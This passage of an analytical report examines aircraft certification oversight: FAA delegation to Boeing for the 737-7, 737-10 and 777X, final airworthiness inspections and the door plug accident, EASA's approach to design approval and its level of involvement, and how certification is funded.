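The engine anti-ice system caused more delay. It could overheat the engine inlet in dry air, and Boeing asked for a temporary exemption so that the FAA could certify the 737-7 before the company had a permanent fix. Boeing withdrew the request in January 2024, after the panel blowout on the MAX 9. The FAA eventually required a redesigned anti-ice system, updated flight-control software and better cockpit alerts, according to ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026). Reuters' *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker* (2026) notes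 that some of these changes also addressed NTSB recommendations.

Boeing flew 976 test flights for the 737-10 and finished the last planned one in July 2026. It then spent the summer on safety assessments and final submissions, according to Airways' *Boeing Taps Ackerman to Review Aircraft Certification*. In late September the FAA said it would withhold approval until Boeing resolved a software problem. If the pilots broke off a landing and then changed the flight path, the automatic vertical navigation could revert to a simpler mode, and they would need extra steps to use vertical navigation on the next approach.

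The FAA decided that the problem was not a safety concern and certified the aircraft on 20 October. Even if this was a false alarm, delaying Boeing by about three weeks was reasonable, because it is hard to tell in advance which odd software behaviour will confuse a crew.

Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the 737-10 is the first commercial aircraft certified under the Act's full requirements, but Congress had relaxed one of them. The Act originally barred the FAA from certifying an airliner after December 2022 without a modern crew-alerting system, which the 737 lacks. Boeing argued that pilots would be safer if all versions of the MAX had similar cockpits. In December 2022, Congress lifted the deadline for the MAX but required two improvements across the fleet: a system to deal with false angle-of-attack readings, and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed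 warnings.

New 737s must have these features from October 2027, and existing MAXs by October 2029. Both dates depend on when the FAA certified the 737-10, so slow certification of that model postponed a safety requirement for all the others. If the FAA had certified it in October 2023, the deadline for existing aircraft would already have passed. Airlines can make the changes before the deadline.

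### The 777X

The FAA held back the 777X at an earlier stage, refusing in a May 2021 letter to let Boeing begin official certification flights. This was partly because a test aircraft had pitched without a command from the pilots in December 2020, and the agency wanted to know that Boeing understood the cause and had fixed it. Official testing began in July 2024.

In September 2026 Boeing still lacked permission to begin testing the 777X for extended operations, which are flights far from any airport where the aircraft could divert. The plan for certifying an engine seal was incomplete, and the engine's maker, GE Aerospace, was doing more tests. Boeing planned to deliver the first aircraft in 2027, about seven years later than originally intended, but acknowledged that some testing could continue into that year. Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* predicted another delay.

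The delays have been expensive for Boeing, which took a $4.9 billion charge on the 777X in October 2025 when it postponed the first delivery to 2027. The 737-10 had 1,555 outstanding orders by the time the FAA approved it, more than 30 percent of Boeing's MAX backlog. Closer review does not explain all of the cost, since the FAA did not cause the pitching or the seal problem. But an agency that relied more on Boeing might have let testing continue while Boeing worked on them.

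### Should the FAA delegate less?

People who want less delegation can point to the 737-7's safety assessments. FAA staff noticed that the assessments were missing assumptions and refused to proceed without them, which they could do only because the agency had not delegated the review. The expert panel's findings on pay and layoffs also suggest that Boeing's unit members are still not fully independent after several years of reform.

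Defenders of delegation reasonably reply that it frees the FAA's few engineers for critical work, and that unit members know the aircraft better than most FAA staff do. If the FAA took over the unit members' work without hiring people of similar skill, its reviews would be more independent but could easily be worse. Delay also carries safety risks, as the postponed improvements to the MAX fleet show.

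No one knows how many serious faults the FAA finds that a company's unit members have missed. Knowing this would give the two sides less to argue about. The 737-7, 737-10 and 777X do not settle the dispute, because all three received much more attention than usual from both Boeing and the FAA, and Boeing had strong reasons to avoid another crash. The 737-7 and 737-10 have also been certified for only a few months, so their safety records are not yet informative.

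Later projects could need less extra time if much of it went into learning the new rules. Stephanie Pope, who runs Boeing's commercial aircraft business, cited "the transition to new certification processes" as one of the difficulties with the 737-7. Boeing has put Doug Ackerman, its vice president of quality, in charge of reviewing its certification processes before it develops its next airliner.

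### Proposals to delegate more

By 2026 Congress was again looking for ways to speed up certification. Senator Peter Welch introduced the Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act in February. The bill focuses on advanced air mobility, which includes electric air taxis, and has bipartisan support, according to Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026) in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote on 22 July, AVweb reported in *Congress Targets AAM Certification Timelines* (2026).

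The proposed *Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act* would require the FAA to publish a certification plan within 180 days, with expected time ranges for the main steps. The agency would also have to revise its guidance on delegation and, where appropriate, turn recurring "issue papers" into general policy. These papers record how the FAA will handle an unusual technical question on one project. Congress.wiki (2026) adds that the bill limits legal claims based on the timelines, so a manufacturer would be less able to use a missed date against the FAA.

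The National Business Aviation Association supports the bill. It complains that certification is unpredictable and welcomes "clearer delegation of routine tasks", according to BlueSky News' *NBAA praises legislation strengthening aviation certification*. The FAA's draft ODA order would also widen delegation, but the expansion Lentz describes concerns the certification of people such as mechanics, not aircraft designs. Separately, the agency has let Boeing resume some final checks on finished aircraft.

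Delegating routine tasks is sensible if the FAA can recognise them. Clearer policy should help it do so for familiar equipment, with which it has decades of experience. Delegation is riskier for electric air taxis, because the FAA has not yet certified a crewed electric aircraft and has little evidence about which tasks will be routine.

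## Who declares each finished aircraft fit to fly

As the last step before delivery, an inspector from the FAA or the manufacturer's ODA unit decides whether a finished aircraft can receive its airworthiness certificate. This is one of the more routine tasks the FAA delegates. The FAA took it away from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, shared it with the company from September 2025, and gave it back in full in July 2026. While they shared the task, FAA and Boeing inspectors checked similar aircraft from the same factories over the same months, which allows a rare comparison of delegated and direct inspection.

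### What the inspector checks

The inspector of a finished aircraft does not reassess the design, which engineers have already approved. This inspection could not have prevented the two MAX crashes, because MCAS was part of the approved design.

The law also requires less of the manufacturer at this stage. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates*, a company with a production certificate can claim an airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft "without further showing", although the FAA may inspect the aircraft first. If a company has only a type certificate, the FAA must inspect every aircraft. Approval of Boeing's aircraft therefore depends mainly on its production certificate, and the final inspection mainly checks that the factory's quality system is working.

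The FAA's *Order 8130.2L*, which took effect in January 2026, sets out the steps for declaring an aircraft fit to fly. The inspector first checks the paperwork to confirm that the type certificate covers this model and serial number, that the aircraft complies with any airworthiness directives, and that the manufacturer has completed its quality procedures and test flights. The inspector should also find out about recent faults in aircraft of the same type.

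Then the inspector examines the aircraft. Some checks are simple. The registration number must be legible from 500 feet, the placards must be in English, and there should be no tools or scrap metal left inside. The hardest check is verifying that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate. Nobody can do this for a whole airliner by looking at it, and the order lets inspectors use records of earlier inspections to confirm that the aircraft's systems work. If the inspector finds faults, the manufacturer must correct them before it gets the airworthiness certificate.

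### Why the FAA took the task back

The FAA told Boeing in November 2019 that it would issue the certificates for all new MAXs itself. It cited the number of aircraft in storage, according to Levin and Johnsson (2019) in *FAA Will Take Over Final Approval of Boeing 737 Max Jets*. Boeing had kept building MAXs after the grounding in March, and one analyst expected it to have 386 in storage by the end of the year. The FAA wrote that it had not considered such a backlog when it delegated the task.

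The agency may also have wanted to show that it was in charge. Boeing's announcement that it hoped to resume deliveries before the end of 2019 had annoyed FAA officials, two people familiar with the matter told Levin and Johnsson. The FAA's conditions for returning the task went well beyond the backlog. AIN (2019) quotes the letter as requiring "fully functional quality control and verification processes", as well as design and production processes that met all the standards for delegation. In October 2020, shortly before the grounding ended, the agency said its staff would review each new MAX individually and in person (FAA, 2021).

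In 2020 Boeing found manufacturing defects in the 787, including very small gaps where sections of the structure joined. It delivered only 14 787s between October 2020 and February 2022, and had 110 awaiting delivery at the end of 2021, according to AviationPros' *When Boeing 787 Deliveries Resume, FAA Will Certify Each Plane Itself* (2022). Boeing and the FAA said the defects posed no immediate danger, so airlines kept flying the 787s they already had. But the FAA wanted to confirm for itself that Boeing's repairs and new procedures worked.

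By then the FAA also had doubts about Boeing's ODA unit. In August 2021 the FAA office overseeing Boeing reported that a substantial number of the engineers doing certification work on the agency's behalf were worried about pressure from managers to work faster. In November it found that Boeing had appointed engineers who lacked the necessary expertise.

The FAA was able to take over these inspections fairly easily. An official told Levin and Johnsson that the agency had enough staff to inspect MAXs as they came off the assembly line. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA had been issuing some 787 certificates all along so that its inspectors could meet their requirements for recent practice. The FAA had delegated most of this task without becoming dependent on Boeing to do it, whereas it had depended on Boeing to approve the 747-400's flight management system.

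### The alternating weeks

On 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA began alternating weeks in issuing airworthiness certificates for MAXs and 787s. The FAA (2025) called this a "limited delegation" covering some of the aircraft and said it followed a thorough review of Boeing's production quality.

On 17 July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue the airworthiness certificates for all 737 MAXs and 787s from the following Monday. The agency said that over the previous eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in the weeks when Boeing issued the certificates and the weeks when the FAA did (FAA, 2026). Outsiders cannot check this claim because the announcement does not include the number of aircraft, the number and severity of faults, or how close two results had to be to count as comparable.

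The basic design was good. The two groups of inspectors alternated weekly, so both saw aircraft from the same production lines at nearly the same time, and a gradual improvement in the factory would have affected both groups' results about equally. If Boeing's inspectors had been much more lenient, they would probably have recorded fewer faults.

The comparison could detect differences in strictness more easily if faults were common. Suppose Boeing built 42 MAXs a month, the official limit for much of this period, and the two sides split eight months of production evenly. Each would have inspected 168 aircraft. At an average of two faults per aircraft, each side would have recorded about 336 faults, and chance alone would rarely make the totals differ by more than about 15 percent. A large difference in strictness about ordinary faults would therefore have shown up in the totals.

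If one aircraft in 200 had a dangerous fault, and the FAA's inspectors caught every such fault while Boeing's caught none, the FAA would expect to find an average of 0.84 faulty aircraft in its half, with a 43 percent chance of finding none. The two sets of findings could then look the same even though Boeing's inspectors had missed every dangerous fault.

Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and knew which weeks were its own. Its inspectors therefore had good reason to be careful, and they may be less careful once the comparison is long over. The schedule might also have let Boeing choose the week in which it presented its more troublesome aircraft, although there is no evidence that it did. Extra care on the assembly line would have improved the aircraft in both sets of weeks, so it would not have biased the comparison, but it would make the results a poorer guide to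 later years.

A stronger test would have been for FAA inspectors to re-examine a random sample of the aircraft Boeing had passed, without telling Boeing in advance which ones. FAA staff already do something similar with designees' findings in type certification. Re-examining the same aircraft would have shown what Boeing's inspectors had missed, except for faults that neither group could see.

### The door plug

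On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737-9 was climbing through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon, when a door plug blew out of its left side. The plug, a panel of about 29 by 59 inches, filled an exit opening that the airline did not need. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

Four bolts should have stopped the door plug from sliding upwards and coming free. Workers at Boeing's Renton factory had removed them on 18 September 2023 to open the plug and repair nearby rivets, according to AvGeekery. Boeing had specialists for opening and closing these plugs, but none of them was working when somebody closed this one. Nobody had properly documented the job, so no quality inspector checked the closed plug, as the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* explains.

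A Boeing photograph in the NTSB's preliminary report shows the plug just before workers refitted the cabin interior. Three of the four bolts are visibly missing, and insulation covers the fourth bolt's location, according to the caption reproduced by the Lynnwood Times (2026). Investigators never found the bolts or learned who had closed the plug without them. Any one of the four could have prevented the accident, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Without them, the plug moved gradually upwards over 154 flights before it came off.

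The FAA was issuing the certificates for all new MAXs when Alaska Airlines took delivery of this one, about three months before the accident. The aircraft therefore passed the government's own inspection with the bolts missing. The inspector does not deserve much of the blame, because by that stage the cabin wall hid the plug's fittings and there was no proper record of the work that would have given anyone a reason to look behind it. A Boeing inspector would have had the same view and records.

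The accident is therefore poor evidence about whether Boeing's inspectors are as good as the FAA's. It does show that the FAA could take back a delegated task and still depend on the company to record what its workers had done.

The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* gives the probable cause as Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers well enough for them to follow its parts-removal process. That process was supposed to ensure that workers documented what they removed and put it back. The NTSB also held the FAA partly responsible for its oversight of the factory, rather than for the final inspection. Boeing had repeatedly failed to follow this process, and the FAA's surveillance and audits had not adequately identified the pattern or ensured that Boeing dealt with it.

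Eleven of the NTSB's 19 new recommendations were for the FAA. Several were meant to help the agency notice recurring problems by changing how it plans audits and tracks faults, and by keeping surveillance and audit records for more than five years so that inspectors could consult them. An inspector who knew that Boeing often lost track of removed parts would have had a reason to watch that work while the cabin wall was still open. The NTSB also called for an independent review of Boeing's safety culture.

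### The production cap

After the accident the FAA limited Boeing to 38 new MAXs a month. The limit let the agency put pressure on the company without suspending its ODA. A cap also doesn't require the FAA to find every fault itself. It costs Boeing money for as long as the agency is dissatisfied, and it can give the factory time to fix its procedures before production speeds up.

The FAA raised the 737 Max production limit to 42 in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*). In May 2026, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the agency supported raising it to 47 and expected Boeing to ask for more (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). The limit reached 47 that summer (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

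The agency loosened two controls on Boeing within a year. At 47 a month, the company can build 564 MAXs a year, 108 more than under the original cap. If the FAA had kept inspecting all of them, this work would have grown by nearly a quarter when the agency was already short of inspectors.

### Whether Boeing should have the task back

The FAA mainly argues that its inspectors can do more good earlier in the process. In 2025 it said that sharing the task would let more of them observe critical stages of assembly, look for trends, and check that mechanics were following the approved design. They would also check whether Boeing's employees could report safety problems without fear of retribution. Bedford told Reuters that Boeing was "doing much better", and that the FAA had aimed to make decisions more collaboratively without softening its requirements.

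The door-plug accident supports this argument. An FAA inspector had a much better chance of noticing the missing bolts in September 2023, while the plug's fittings were exposed, than at the final inspection.

The case against delegation relies on the same accident. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, said in June 2025 that the faults behind it should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA, and called the agency "the absolute last barrier of defense", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing*. She said this a year before the FAA returned the task, so she was not commenting on that decision. But if the FAA is the last barrier, it is odd for the manufacturer to do the last inspection. The NTSB had also found the FAA's factory oversight ineffective, and the FAA now wants to rely on that oversight more.

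The FAA describes Boeing's ODA unit as "an independent group within the company", yet the 2024 expert panel found that managers could still punish its members through pay and layoffs. An inspector who holds up a delivery immediately costs the company money, so managers are probably more tempted to apply pressure here than in much design work.

On balance, the FAA's decision seems reasonable, provided the inspectors it frees go to the assembly line. In its announcement, the agency promised continued inspections and audits but set no target for additional hours on the line. The agency would also be wise to keep issuing a few certificates itself, as it used to on the 787. Otherwise its inspectors will gradually lose the practice that allowed them to take over in 2019 and 2022.

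## How Europe approves design organisations and chooses what to check

A member of Boeing's ODA unit who finds that a part complies with the rules is acting for the FAA, whereas an Airbus engineer doing the corresponding job is acting for Airbus. European law makes the manufacturer responsible for establishing that its whole design complies, and EASA decides how much of that work to check before it issues the type certificate.

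### From national authorities to EASA

In the early 1970s European countries still had their own design codes, which was awkward for Concorde and the first Airbus, because companies in several countries were building them together. The national authorities formed the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) to write a common code based on the FAA's. Mead, whose GAO team studied the JAA in 1992, reported that the first complete edition of the code let countries keep more than 80 requirements of their own. The A320 project put pressure on the authorities to agree, and they had removed these requirements by 1988.

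In 1987 the authorities also agreed to form joint teams that would examine each new design once, on behalf of all of them. But the JAA had no legal powers, so each country still issued its own certificate.

None of the European authorities that GAO visited used designees. Britain's system was closer to the present European one. The British authority could approve a whole company, such as British Aerospace, to produce reports and analyses, which its own staff then evaluated.

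Manufacturers had a lot of influence over the rules. In the JAA group that drafted rules on aircraft structures, eight of the 14 members represented manufacturers and six represented authorities. The group worked by consensus, and a board of officials had the final say. Still, an industry majority on a rule-writing group is at least as worrying a route to capture as letting designees sign approvals, because a bad rule affects every aircraft it covers.

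EASA took over certification from the JAA in 2003. According to EASA's *What does the Agency do?*, national authorities had interpreted the common standards differently, which made regulation less efficient and raised the industry's costs. EASA could apply one set of rules with the force of EU law, but it still had few engineers. Turner reported for Flight International that in 2006 the agency had 130 certification staff and outsourced two-thirds of its work to the national authorities. Its certification director said it could easily move a package of support work on an aircraft such as the 787 from the British authority to, say, the Italian one.

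EASA still pays national authorities and accredited outside bodies to help with certification and with overseeing companies. Its *Management Board Decision 07-2026* (2026) gives this year's outsourcing budget as €26 million, spread over 3,500 contracts, or about €7,400 each. In June the board added a reserve of €3.5 million, citing higher travel costs and more applications than expected in some areas of oversight.

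So EASA relies on other organisations' engineers, but this is not dependence on the regulated firm. An engineer at a national authority can judge Airbus's work without being on Airbus's payroll. But a government with an Airbus factory in its country has an interest in the company's success. This may be one reason why EU law, as set out in EASA's *Article 62* (2018), requires member states to ensure that their authorities make technical decisions independently.

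### The approved design organisation

A European manufacturer needs a design organisation approval before it starts designing an airliner. EASA issues this approval, which covers the company's design capability and internal checks, under the EU certification rules known as Part 21. In 2022 GAO published a comparison of the American and European systems. It relied on written answers from EASA and interviews with industry, including Airbus, for the European side.

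EASA examines whether the managers and key engineers are qualified, whether the rest of the company can interfere with them, and whether their handbook explains how they will show compliance and audit themselves. The company must also have a *design assurance system*, the procedures and people that control and supervise its designs. This system must include an independent check of the company's demonstrations of compliance.

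Airbus described to GAO how this works. The design engineer shows that a part complies and signs a document to that effect. A *compliance verification engineer*, supervised by the company's office of airworthiness, then reviews the technical basis and either rejects the document or signs it too. The office collects the accepted findings and sends them to EASA, whose engineers review a sample from the high-risk areas.

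EASA does not allow compliance verification engineers to check systems they helped to design. The FAA allows ODA unit members to do so, although Boeing said its own do not in practice. Airbus is stricter than EASA requires, because its verification engineers do no design work. They do advise designers on how a decision could affect compliance. This helps them understand the design, but it could also make them reluctant to reject something they had recommended.

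A separate group audits every part of the design organisation, including its suppliers. EASA reviews these audits and does its own audits, choosing their timing and type based on the organisation's activities and record.

In return, the company can approve some things itself. The rules and guidance in EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications* indicate that these include certain parts of the flight manual and minor design changes within the terms of its approval. A minor change has no appreciable effect on airworthiness.

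EASA can limit, suspend or revoke the approval. An airliner manufacturer that lost it would have to stop both design and certification work, whereas an American company that lost its ODA could continue with FAA staff and individual designees making the findings. The European penalty is harsher, so it is probably even harder to use against a company as large as Airbus. EASA told GAO it would consider this penalty only if a company failed to deal adequately with problems EASA had identified. EASA cannot itself fine a company, but it can propose that the European Commission take action.

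### Acting for the firm or for the state

Strictly speaking, the European system is not delegation, because EASA has not handed over a task of its own. The company's engineers never represent the government, so the law does not require them to serve both their employer and the government. But they also cannot tell an impatient manager that they are acting for the authority.

This difference probably matters less to the engineers than to lawyers. In both systems, the manufacturer's employees review most of the evidence, and rules forbid the company from interfering with them.

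The two authorities differ more in what they can inspect. EASA's approval covers everyone who contributes directly to the design, so its auditors can ask how the company reached a design decision. The FAA audits the ODA unit's certification work. It expects the company's designers to reveal everything relevant, but GAO found that the manufacturer largely decides what they share, "without verification by FAA".

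Boeing's designers had much of the information about MCAS that the FAA lacked. An auditor with access to their files might have found the record of the test pilot's slow response in the simulator. But the auditor would have needed a reason to look at MCAS, because an airliner project produces far too many files to read them all.

When EASA reviews a project at the end, its staff also judge whether the findings they sample are technically sound, while the FAA does not usually check the technical basis independently in its final review. This should give EASA a better chance of catching a mistake in the reasoning. However, GAO did not test how well EASA's oversight works and could not tell whether either system led to safer aircraft.

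### Level of involvement

EASA calls its choice of what to check its *level of involvement*. In EASA's 2016 proposal, companies would have to suggest how much of their own work the agency should verify. The European Commission added risk-based verification to Part 21 in 2019. The method has five steps:

1. The company divides the project into *compliance demonstration items*, groups of tests, analyses and data that people can sensibly assess together.
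2. It rates each item as novel or not, and as complex or not. A technology counts as novel if it is new to this company, even if others have used it for years. An analysis that is sensitive to its assumptions is complex.
3. It combines these ratings with its own record in that technical field, which EASA rates as high, medium, low or unknown. The result is the likelihood that the item contains a failure to comply that nobody has noticed.
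4. It rates the item as critical or non-critical, according to the harm such a failure could do. An item is critical if, for example, it could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, or if it appreciably affects the pilots' displays, controls or alerts.
5. It combines likelihood and criticality into a risk class from 1 to 4, and proposes what EASA should check. EASA accepts the proposal or changes it.

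The table below merges EASA's separate tables for likelihood and risk class. The first number in each cell is the risk class for a non-critical item, and the second is for a critical item.

| Company's record | Neither novel nor complex | Either novel or complex | Both novel and complex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 |
| Medium | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 |
| Low or unknown | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 |

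EASA does not check class 1 items. For class 2 it typically reviews a small portion of the data and may attend a few tests. For class 3 it reviews a large amount of data and takes part in some tests. For class 4 it also interprets the results in detail and takes part in many tests. Under the guidance in EASA (2024), the agency's own crews fly none of the flight test points for class 1, a small number for class 2, an agreed subset for class 3 and a large number for class 4.

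EASA is involved in a few tasks whatever the class. One is classifying failures that affect the aircraft's handling, if the company does this through flight or simulator tests.

Suppose a company wants to show the strength of a wing fitting made from a familiar alloy, with an analysis method it has used many times. The item is not novel or complex, but it is critical because the fitting is a main part of the structure and the aircraft could crash if it broke. If the company has a high rating, the item is class 1 and EASA does not check it. With a medium rating it is class 2, and for a newcomer with no record it is class 3.

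The 787's lithium-ion battery is a good example of a novel item, although Boeing certified it under the American system before Europe had this method. EASA's examples of novelty include new fire threats and energy storage devices. The battery was also complex, because its safety case depended on an assumption about short circuits and Boeing had shared the work with Thales and GS Yuasa. It was critical because Boeing classified a battery fire as catastrophic. The battery would therefore be class 3 for a company with a high rating and class 4 for any other.

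EASA can reasonably leave the wing fitting to an experienced company, because EASA's engineers have limited time and such a company is unlikely to get the fitting wrong. The treatment of the battery is harder to defend. An item from a highly rated company never reaches class 4, even if it is novel, complex and critical. But a good record with older technology is weak evidence that a company understands a new one, and a second opinion is most useful when the technology is new. EASA can still move an item to a higher class if it records its reasons, and it would be sensible to do so here.

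### Where the ratings come from

The method's main weakness is that EASA learns about a design mostly from the company that wants it approved. EASA has its own evidence of the company's record, from audits and earlier projects, but the other ratings depend on facts about the design that the company knows first.

How much checking a system gets can depend on how the company describes it, as MCAS shows. Boeing had called MCAS an addition to an existing system and rated its unwanted activation in normal flight below hazardous. A European company with a medium rating that described MCAS this way, and called it simple, could have proposed class 1, which means no checking. An accurate description would have presented MCAS as a new function that relied on an assumption about pilots and could cause a crash. That would have put it in class 4, which gets the most intensive checking.

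The 2024 guidance closes part of this gap. Under it, an item is critical if it alters the aircraft's handling, including through flight-control functions, or if the company is not yet sure whether it does. MCAS would now be critical even if its failure were rated as major. But a critical item from a company with a high rating is still class 1 if it is neither novel nor complex, so EASA would also have to question the novelty and complexity ratings.

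EASA has other ways to find a mistake. It can ask for any compliance data, whatever the class. Its auditors sample project files separately from certification, and the company must report difficulties that could change the level of involvement. These safeguards should work fairly well against honest mistakes but are weaker against concealment, because EASA is unlikely to ask for a test result it doesn't know exists.

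The procedure also slightly favours the company's proposal, because EASA can agree by accepting the certification programme but must record its analysis if it disagrees. The ratings are crude, since a slightly unfamiliar sensor and an entirely new way of controlling the aircraft can both count as "novel". In its replies to industry comments on *Criteria for the determination of the Agency's level of involvement*, EASA said it had not added weighting factors for novelty or complexity because it wanted to keep the process simple.

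A high rating may also be hard to lose, because it leads to fewer checks, which give EASA less evidence that the rating is wrong. Sampling files is the best protection against this, if EASA does enough of it.

The method is still better than leaving each engineer to choose what to examine, because it requires the company to write down what is new and gives EASA specific claims to dispute. EASA added criteria for cybersecurity in 2024. Its *NPA 2024-04 (A)* (2024) proposed changes to Part 21 to make the rules more efficient to apply and align them with industry practice.

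### How EASA accepted the 737 MAX

Under a 2008 agreement between the United States and the EU, the manufacturer's home authority certifies an aircraft's design. The other authority then *validates* it, confirming that the design meets its own standards while relying on much of the first authority's work. EASA therefore validates American aircraft instead of certifying them from scratch.

Manufacturers had complained for years about the cost of satisfying two authorities. In Mead's 1992 review, Douglas said the JAA had interpreted rules for the MD-11 differently from the FAA, including one on damage from an exploding engine. It said such differences had cost the company $21 million. The FAA had repeated many of the JAA's tests on the A320.

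EASA validated the 737 MAX in March 2017, the month the FAA certified it. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that its team had concentrated on the main new features it had heard about, such as the engines, the cockpit displays and the electronically controlled spoilers. It also looked at other topics, including false airspeed readings and the rules on wiring. But nobody had adequately pointed out to EASA that MCAS was new or critical.

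An authority with no designees at Boeing therefore missed the fault for much the same reason as the FAA. This suggests that divided loyalty among Boeing's unit members was not the whole problem. It also shows that a second review can miss the same fault as the first, because two authorities given the same incomplete description are likely to overlook the same things.

On 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA grounded the aircraft, EASA suspended all MAX flights in Europe. In April it told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's changes itself and carry out a wider review of the flight-control system and everything connected to it. This work took over 20 months.

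EASA's pilots tested various failures in a simulator, and some of the results differed from those in Boeing's documents. Its engineers also found that damage to a single bundle of wires could move the stabiliser without a command from the pilots. The original certification should have ruled this out. EASA could not blame this oversight entirely on what Boeing had left out, because it had looked at the wiring rules itself in 2017.

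EASA allowed the MAX to return to service in January 2021. Its main conditions were:

- new flight-control software, designed so that no single failure, including a faulty sensor, could cause the kind of nose-down movement that led to the crashes
- separated wiring for the stabiliser
- a working warning on every aircraft when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree
- revised procedures and practical training for pilots
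- a sensor test and a flight without passengers before each aircraft returned to service.

EASA also banned the MAX from flying certain high-precision approaches. Boeing had not done suitable tests of how a sensor failure would affect these approaches, and EASA's own simulator tests did not fully support allowing them. Boeing agreed to develop better protection against false angle-of-attack readings for the 737-10 and then fit it to the existing fleet. Congress later required something similar.

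The agency concluded that the weaknesses in how Boeing had developed MCAS "were not an isolated case". It found faults in other safety assessments, though none that made the aircraft unsafe. Boeing agreed to improve its methods for the 737-10 and all later 737s.

EASA described this review as fully independent, and it did reach its own conclusions, but it still needed Boeing's engineering simulator. Even a well-staffed authority that distrusts a manufacturer may have nowhere else to test that manufacturer's aircraft. The pandemic limited EASA pilots' access to the simulator, so for one failure EASA relied partly on tests by other authorities and planned to finish its own assessment after the MAX was flying again.

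### Mutual recognition after the MAX

Mutual recognition continued after the crashes. In 2022 GAO reported that both authorities still said they aimed to accept each other's decisions without further review, but acknowledged that they were still some way from doing so. EASA meanwhile planned to use its validation of the 737-10 to verify that Boeing had improved its safety assessments. In January 2024 GAO noted that foreign authorities may extensively review American designs that are higher-risk and use new technology.

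The two sets of rules still differ. In a 2021 comparison, the FAA counted 48 requirements for airliners that EASA did not have, while EASA had identified 63 that the FAA lacked. For example, the FAA requires an airliner's tail to survive hitting an eight-pound bird, while EASA requires only four pounds. EASA has an extra rule meant to stop the latches of certain fuselage doors from moving to the latched position unless an open door would be obvious before flight. Boeing and Airbus both said they design to the stricter requirement, so passengers on either side of the Atlantic can benefit from both sets of rules.

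Relying on another authority's work is easiest to justify for routine tests, since repeating them costs money and rarely reveals anything. It is much harder to justify for assumptions about how pilots will behave. Before the crashes, neither the FAA nor EASA had properly tested Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS, and EASA could have done so without repeating any of the FAA's work.

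## Who pays for certification

Airbus pays EASA a fee for reviewing its designs. Boeing pays the FAA nothing for the same service, but it employs most of the people who check its designs on the FAA's behalf. An authority's source of funding could affect its independence and how many engineers it can afford.

### Three budgets

| Authority | Budget | Largest source | Other sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
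| FAA's Aircraft Certification Service | $379.2m (fiscal 2026) | Appropriations by Congress | None listed separately |
| EASA, whole agency | €259.1m (2026) | Fees and charges, €171.3m | EU contribution, €45.2m; budget corrections, €37.6m; other, €5.1m |
| UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), whole agency | £237.0m (2026/27) | Charges on those it regulates, £163.0m | Government grant, £42.2m; charges for using airspace, £30.1m; other, £1.7m |

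The American figure comes from a letter in which the AIA, the manufacturers' association, asks Congress for at least as much in 2027. The others come from EASA's *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026) and the CAA's *Statutory Charges FY2026/27 Consultation Response Document* (2026). The totals are not directly comparable because EASA and the CAA do much besides certifying aircraft. The CAA, for example, regulates Heathrow's prices.

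Little of the American money comes from general taxation. The FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* shows that about 95 percent of the agency's spending on operations comes from a trust fund, which users of the aviation system finance mainly through taxes on tickets and fuel. Airlines and passengers probably bear much of the cost in Europe too, through the price of aircraft. The two systems differ more in how the amount is set, since Congress votes on the FAA's budget each year, while EASA's income depends largely on how many applications and certificates it handles.

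EASA expects 22 percent more from fees and charges in 2026 than it did in 2025. A study group set up by its board had recommended fees high enough to cover all costs and a new charge on airspace users, according to *EASA feedback on Fees and Charges 2026*, a notice from the airline association ERA. The CAA also tries to make regulated firms pay for its core work. Government grants partly fund its work on innovation and sustainability. They also pay for some permanent posts, which the CAA considers a risk because grants vary.

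### The bill for one airliner

Suppose a company takes five years to certify a new airliner with a maximum weight of 350 tonnes, about the size of a large 777.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2347* (2025) sets the European fee at €2,885,540 for the first year. After that, the company pays 1/365 of this amount per day, or about €7,900. Five years would cost €14.4 million at 2026 rates, plus travel expenses.

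Britain charges by weight. The rate was £3,821 per 500 kilograms in the scheme published by the CAA (2023) and £4,115 in a later one. At the later rate, the charge for this aircraft would be about £2.9 million. The scheme has further provisions for investigations that cost more than the initial charge, as a new airliner's probably would. A newer scheme took effect in April 2026, so the current rate is probably a little higher. The example is hypothetical, since manufacturers of such large airliners certify them elsewhere first.

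The FAA charges no fee for certification in the United States, but the work still costs the agency money. It spent more than 100,000 hours on the Boeing 777. Its safety organisation now budgets about $202,000 per full-time employee for salaries and expenses, or roughly $100 an hour, so the same hours would cost about $10 million today.

No published figure seems to exist for what a manufacturer spends on its own checkers, called designees. An internal FAA study found that the agency had delegated 95 percent of certification activities on the 747-400. If the FAA's hours on the 777 were the other 5 percent, designees would have worked 1.9 million hours, worth about $190 million at the FAA's rates. The true figure could easily be half or double that, because the study counted activities instead of hours and covered a different aircraft.

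| Payment | United States | EU | UK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant to authority | Nothing | €14.4m plus travel | £2.9m, probably more |
| Applicant to its own checkers | Very roughly $190m | No published estimate | No published estimate |
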